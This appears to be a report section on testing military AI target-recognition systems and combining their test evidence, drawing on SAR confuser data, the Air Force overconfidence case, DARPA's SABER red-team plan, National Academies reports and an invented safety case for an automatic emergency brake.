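Dungan, Ash and colleagues provide a more realistic source of confusers in *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research*, with radar data on 33 civilian vehicles seen from every direction. But combining these data with MSTAR targets could let a network reject every civilian vehicle by telling the two radars apart, without learning anything about vehicles. Targets and confusers should therefore be recorded by the same radar, over the same kinds of ground.

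Testers also need to report how similar the confusers are to the targets, and human judgement is a poor guide to this. Milligan measured the distances between vehicle types in the network's feature space, using radar images taken from a narrow range of directions. The two closest were the T-62, a tank, and the ZIL-131, a truck. Testers could instead leave out one known type at a time, retrain the network and count how often it gives the missing type each of the other labels. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, ran a similar test with eight of the ten MSTAR types as targets and two as confusers.

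The ratio of confusers to targets varies from place to place, so testers should report the acceptance rates for both. Users can then put their own ratio into the formula. This ratio has to describe the images that reach the classifier, because an earlier program usually scans the whole scene and passes on only the parts that might contain a target. If that program removes most trees but few trucks, trucks will make up a larger share of the classifier's input than of the scene.

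Finally, testers must say whether they used any confusers to train the system or set its threshold. As with other unknown objects, they should set the threshold with one group of confusers and measure the reported rejection rate with another group that contains different vehicle types.

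## Trials of whole systems, and the tools and guidance for them

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that was right about 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident in its answers. He said the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its performance fell sharply when it then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed in its news digest that month.

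The 90 percent was the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. Defense One reports that the program did well under the original conditions but not how well, so the size of the drop is unknown. The article also leaves out the program's name, the number of images, and whether the errors were missed missiles, false alarms or wrong labels.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, though Defense One calls the change "a subtle tweak". Simpson plausibly blamed the training data, but the experiment as described can't show which change lowered accuracy. To find out, testers would need eight tests, one for each combination of old and new sensor, angle and number of missiles. If accuracy fell in the four tests with the steep angle but not in the other four, the developers would know to collect more images from above.

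Simpson worried more about the false confidence than the low accuracy. A program with an average confidence of 90 percent would probably have acted on most of its wrong labels, even under a rule that referred every label with a confidence below 80 percent to an officer.

### How a wrong label becomes a wrong action

A wrong label does no harm if a later part of the system corrects it. Seif and colleagues describe a drone system with three parts. A detector draws a box around each person or vehicle in the video. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, numbers each object and logs its path. A mapping program then uses markers at known positions to place the paths on a plan of the field. The tracker can follow a truck through a frame in which the detector missed it, but it can also swap the numbers of two trucks that pass each other. An error in the map can put a correctly labelled truck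 on the wrong road.

Combining labels from several frames removes some errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 percent of frames, and the system needs three correct labels out of five. If the errors are independent, the system fails less than 1 percent of the time. If the errors always occur together, as when one shadow spoils all five frames, it still fails 10 percent of the time. If the classifier is right on only 25 percent of frames and its errors are independent, the rule lowers the system's success rate to about 10 percent.

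Other sensors can catch errors that persist from frame to frame. The National Academies contrast 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a common requirement that a safety-critical system make no more than one error in a billion, but don't say whether that means a billion images, decisions or hours. The 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper and must be a top-5 figure, because top-1 results were much lower at the time. Even with this generous figure, the rest of the system would have to cut the error rate by a factor of 30 million. Two more safeguards that each independently let through 1 error in 1,000 would cut it by a factor of a million, leaving 30 errors in a billion.

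Testers have to measure how often people review labels in practice, as well as how well they review them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that under US targeting doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike, but target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional. Suppose the drone's officer catches 90 percent of the wrong labels he reviews but reviews only half of them. Then 55 percent of the errors get past him.

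The last safeguard is a monitor that watches the model in use and responds when its performance drops, for example by sending the drone home. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends that testers deliberately make the model fail and check whether the monitor detects the failure. It also warns that models can't reliably recognise unfamiliar data, so a monitor shouldn't depend only on the model's own scores. Some outputs are easy to check independently. The National Academies note that a car's prediction of where a pedestrian will walk can be compared with her actual path a few seconds later. Checking the label "truck" independently requires someone to go and look at the vehicle.

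Errors can disappear or grow on the way through a system, so testers need scores for the parts and for the whole. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024) describes a way to get both for equipment that protects sites from hostile drones. Testers score detection, tracking and identification separately and in combination, in scenarios that the equipment's users choose. Testers don't need to know how a product works inside, so they can compare products with different designs. Developers can use the separate scores to find where an error began, and users can tell from the combined score whether it mattered.

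### Combining simulations, hardware tests and flights

Simulations cost less than test flights but are less realistic because they leave things out. Seif and colleagues want testers to treat results from both as one body of evidence. They use "fidelity" to mean how accurately a test reproduces the system and its surroundings, and illustrate it with their drone system.

For tracking people, they used the original video and two blurred versions. For tracking vehicles, they used a Ryze Tello drone with a low-resolution camera and a Parrot ANAFI drone with a higher resolution and better viewing angles. They also compared a model's performance on scenes from video games and footage from a real battlefield.

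They scored the detector with the F1 measure, which combines wrong and missed detections:

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + W + M}$$

where $C$ is the number of correct detections, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $M$ the number of missed objects. With 80 correct, 10 wrong and 20 missed, the score is 0.84. With 20 wrong and 10 missed it is also 0.84, although a drone that misses trucks and a drone that sees trucks where there are none cause different kinds of harm.

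A map of the errors was more informative, showing that most wrong and missing detections were near the edges of the picture. Developers often keep their detailed test data to themselves, but Seif and colleagues suggest that developers could share summaries like this one with government testers. The testers would then know to fly more trials in which vehicles enter from the side, and the drone's designers might decide to ignore labels until a vehicle is well inside the frame.

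Seif and colleagues do not calculate a combined result. They list it as work still to be done and point to Bayesian statistics and to methods from materials science, where engineers combine simulations and experiments at different scales. A simple statistical method, the control variate, shows what is possible. Testers fly a small number of scenarios, simulate the same ones, and simulate many more that they don't fly. The estimate is

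$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}_{\text{flown}} + \beta\,(\bar{x}_{\text{all}} - \bar{x}_{\text{flown}})$$

where $\bar{y}_{\text{flown}}$ is the average result of the real flights, $\bar{x}_{\text{flown}}$ the average of the simulations of those flights, $\bar{x}_{\text{all}}$ the average of all the simulations, and $\beta$ a weight that the testers choose.

Suppose the drone finds 80 percent of the trucks in 20 real flights. The simulator predicts 90 percent for the same 20 scenarios and 84 percent for 2,000 scenarios drawn from the whole range of operating conditions. The simulator overestimates the detection rate, but its results also indicate that the 20 flights were easier than average. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate is 80 + (84 − 90), or 74 percent.

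The benefit of the simulations depends on their correlation $\rho$ with the flights. With the best choice of $\beta$ and enough simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to $1-\rho^2$ times what the flights alone would give. At a correlation of 0.9, 20 flights with simulations give as precise an estimate as about 105 flights without them. At 0.3, they are equivalent to only 22. Testers can measure the correlation only by flying and simulating the same scenarios, and this tells them little about rare failures, because 20 flights may not include one.

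Between simulations and flights, testers can put the drone's real computer and camera on a bench and play scenes to them. This finds faults that tests on an office computer miss. Suppose the model is equally accurate on each image on both computers, but takes a tenth of a second per image on the office computer and half a second on the drone's small processor. On the drone, a truck driving at 15 metres a second then moves 7.5 metres between images, more than the length of many trucks, and the tracker can more easily confuse it with the truck behind.

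The Pentagon also has reason to combine evidence because several groups test its systems. Contractors test first, then government engineers test during development, and finally military users test under realistic conditions. Seif and colleagues point out that these groups have different aims and reproduce real operations to different degrees, which makes their results hard to combine. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says in its *2025 Annual Report* that it will try to use data from all these stages and will overhaul its test policy and manuals. The plan should reduce duplicate tests, provided contractors record the conditions of each test well enough for others to judge what it represents.

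### Software for testing models

The US military has its own collection of test software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* describes the JATIC products as tools for testing models and for making the tests reproducible and traceable. MetroStar, a contractor, gives the most detailed list of the products in *Integrating AI Into Government Agencies*.

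JATIC's data tools check for wrong labels, odd images and differences between sets of images, and help testers judge whether they have enough data. Its natural robustness tools add rain, snow, blur, noise or compression to test images. Its performance tools calculate accuracy and calibration, both overall and by subclass. Given labelled images from the new sensor, these tools could have revealed the Air Force program's false confidence.

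HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, tests models under attack. The toolbox is an IBM library that DARPA's GARD programme helped to develop. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM made HEART with the JATIC programme for military uses such as drones and surveillance, and released it as open-source software.

In DARPA's more ambitious Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme, some research teams are developing mathematical theories that predict what a transformer network will output, with guaranteed limits on its performance. Another team checks the predictions. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces that the company received $3.7 million to build the checking software, called MAGNET. Suppose a theory guarantees at least 95 percent accuracy on a certain kind of image. If MAGNET runs the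 model on 10,000 such images and finds 90 percent accuracy, either the theory is wrong or the images fall outside its assumptions. If it finds 96 percent, the result is consistent with the theory, but the theory could still fail on other images.

| Tool | Input | Output | Maturity | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JATIC data quality | Images and labels | Suspected label errors, odd images, differences between sets | Products available, according to MetroStar | Conditions that nobody photographed |
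| JATIC natural robustness | Images and chosen alterations | Altered test images | As above | Whether real weather has the same effect |
| JATIC model performance | Model outputs and correct labels | Accuracy, calibration, results by subclass | As above | What the system does with a wrong label |
| HEART | Model, images and chosen attacks | Performance under attack | Open-source release | Attacks that the testers did not choose |
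| MAGNET | A theory's prediction, a model and data | Whether the prediction held | In development in December 2025 | Tracking, other sensors and human review |

The maturity column relies on what developers and contractors say about their own products. MetroStar writes that JATIC once had no users and that interest from large military programmes is now growing. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many faults the tools find. MetroStar's list of JATIC's focus areas includes the item "Policy Compliance Map, etc?", so at least part of the list reads like a plan rather than a catalogue of finished software.

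Like STAR, these tools test nothing beyond the model's output. A tester could use them all on the drone's classifier and still not know whether the tracker swaps trucks or the officer reads the labels. The CDAO treats testing a model as only part of the work, and its four frameworks for test plans cover models, the integration of systems, the people who use them, and operations. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) states that its guidance should let testers without machine learning expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution". That is a reasonable aim for routine work, but the remaining 10 to 20 percent may contain the failures that matter most for safety.

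### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies' 2023 report found the same imbalance in the Air Force, whose work on AI had concentrated on computer vision and language programs and had not yet fully addressed the testing of whole systems. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and no standard way to measure how well people and AI work together. Projects made up their own test procedures, although most of those the committee reviewed followed sound commercial practice. The committee wanted one senior official with the authority to change this across the Air Force and Space Force.

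The committee was also sceptical about much of the research on attacks. Many published attacks need free access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to have when a military system has its usual protections. Tests on standard image collections also don't reproduce attacks in the field. HEART can make attack tests easier to run, but it doesn't show which attacks an enemy could carry out.

The 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning also covers cars, medical robots and power grids, and reaches similar conclusions. It distinguishes three properties. Reliability is good performance in expected conditions, robustness is good performance in moderately different conditions, and resilience is the ability to cope with or recover from the unexpected. Researchers have worked mostly on the reliability of models, begun to work on robustness, and largely neglected resilience. A resilience test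 for the drone might involve covering its camera with mud in mid-flight and checking whether it still gets home. The committee calls methods for evaluating whole systems in their real surroundings "largely a green field".

Both reports assessed the state of testing and did not measure how often systems fail. The 2023 committee said that the lack of formal guidance made even this assessment difficult. The committees' agreement still matters, because the Air Force has tested aircraft and weapons for 75 years, the other fields have long traditions of safety engineering, and the missing methods are specific to machine learning.

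### Current military trials

DARPA began a programme in 2025 to test whole systems under attack. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out a plan for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military vehicles that use AI. Bastian, who manages the programme, argues that the risk to these systems is unknown because nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. He told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the surroundings, sensors and data links.

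The plan takes 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on a driverless ground vehicle and nine on a drone, and the last two months are for writing up. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The main measure for the ground vehicle is its average speed over difficult terrain with and without the red team's interference. The main measure for the drone is how often a mission succeeds.

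SABER scores the red team with the formula

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a standard scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. The red team should raise $R$ by 20 percent over its first result by the third experiment, and the goal for the fourth is 40 percent.

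The goal could be reached without the attacks becoming more harmful. Suppose the three weights are equal, and in the first experiment the vehicle keeps 80 percent of its speed, with $T$ and $C$ both at 1. Then $R$ is 1.07. If the red team later takes 40 percent less time at 40 percent lower cost, $R$ rises by 40 percent to 1.5, even though the vehicle still keeps 80 percent of its speed. Anyone assessing the vehicle therefore needs $P$ as a separate figure.

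For the drone, the slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack and the success rate as the normal measure. Taken literally, this makes $P$ rise and $R$ fall as an attack does more damage, the reverse of the programme's aim. Using the success rate under attack instead would correct this.

Average speed is also a poor measure of safety. A vehicle loses points for slowing down when its camera is unreliable, although the National Academies want a car to slow down when it cannot identify an object. A vehicle that drives at full speed towards a person it has failed to detect loses no points unless it crashes. SABER's results will be more useful for safety if the teams also record collisions, near misses and unnecessary stops.

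Kitware (2026) announced on 4 May 2026 that it had won a two-year SABER contract worth $4 million, with Scientific Systems Company as a partner. Kitware will write evaluation software and take part in field tests. The announcement, like Bastian's slides and interview, describes the teams' plans and gives no measurements.

The US Army is trying out a system closer to the imaginary drone. ExecutiveGov reported in 2026 that the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, had tested aided target recognition software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to adapt it for drones. The Army trains the models on images from a range of environments so they can find hidden or camouflaged targets. It is combining the software with a program that lets several drones work together, and then plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

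Working with soldiers at this stage is good practice because they may notice problems that an accuracy score doesn't measure, such as labels that appear too late to be useful. But ExecutiveGov gives no error rates, number of flights or list of confusers. The 25 percent figure from the Air Force experiment is still the most specific result in these accounts of military trials, and it is a general's rough recollection ("maybe about 25 percent") with no sample size.

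### From test results to approval

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supplies some of the guidance that the National Academies found missing two years earlier. It advises government teams that test systems during development, and it acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

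The guidebook mainly recommends involving testers much earlier. They should help write the requirements, so each one can be tested with the time and money available. A requirement such as "The drone shall recognise trucks reliably" can't be tested. A better version might require the drone to label 95 percent of army trucks correctly from heights of 100 to 300 metres in light rain, and to label fewer than 1 in 100 field ambulances as trucks. Testers should also help plan how the military will use the system, since a drone that only suggests places to look needs different evidence from one that selects targets. The guidebook recommends mathematical proofs as a supplement to physical tests.

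In the process that Seif and colleagues describe, testers plan and run the tests, analyse the data and report to officials, who weigh the results alongside cost, schedule and technical risk when deciding whether to approve a system. For autonomous weapons, a 2023 directive adds a review by the operational test office. The National Academies quote the directive's standard, which is "sufficient confidence that the probability and consequences of failures have been minimized" under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Unlike a safety integrity level, this standard contains no number, so an official has to judge how much confidence is sufficient. The official can also approve a system for some conditions only, such as daylight and dry weather.

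UL 4600, a civil standard that Seif and colleagues list among the emerging standards for machine learning, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It calls for a safety case, a written argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. The developer has to propose and defend a failure rate, because the standard does not set one for every product. Car makers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal rules, so following UL 4600 does not amount to government permission. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and a committee of the engineering association SAE are doing similar work for aviation.

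### A short safety argument for an emergency brake

Here is an invented safety argument for a car that brakes automatically when either its camera or its radar detects a pedestrian. The main claim is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in fewer than 2 of 10,000 encounters, in daylight, in dry weather or rain, at up to 50 kilometres an hour.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The camera system misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 100 | 300 independent encounters without a miss |
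| The radar misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the pedestrians that the camera misses | 300 independent encounters in which the camera missed the pedestrian and the radar did not |
| After a detection, the car fails to brake in fewer than 1 of 10,000 cases | Conventional safety analysis of the electronics and brakes, and track tests |
| Outside the stated conditions, the car switches the function off and warns the driver | Trials at night, in fog and in snow |

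In the argument, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in fewer than 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, encounters. Adding the 1 in 10,000 for a failure after detection gives 2 in 10,000. Each of the two sensor claims has 95 percent confidence, so the confidence that both are true is at least 90 percent, before counting doubt about the other claims.

The radar claim is the hardest to support. If the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 100, testers need about 30,000 encounters to collect 300 misses. They could cover the lens and test the radar alone with 300 ordinary pedestrians, but this would show only how well the radar detects them. The camera may miss mainly children who step out from behind parked vans, and the vans' strong echoes may hide the same children from the radar.

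Other tests can strengthen the argument without replacing these encounters. If robustness scores under IEEE 3129-2023 showed that the camera system is weak in heavy rain, the testers should include more rain among the 300 encounters or exclude heavy rain from the claim. Tests with unfamiliar images would help show whether the car can detect that it has left its operating conditions.

The argument also doesn't cover needless braking. Either sensor can trigger the brake, so their false alarms add up. If each sensor causes one needless stop in 10,000 kilometres, the car makes about two over that distance, and a driver behind may run into it when it stops. The developer needs a separate claim about these stops, with its own evidence.

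Writing the argument down makes it easier to see what a change to the car affects. If the developer retrains the camera's classifier, the evidence about the electronics and brakes is still valid, but the camera needs evidence from 300 new encounters. The radar claim also needs new evidence, even though the radar hasn't changed, because the new classifier will miss different pedestrians.
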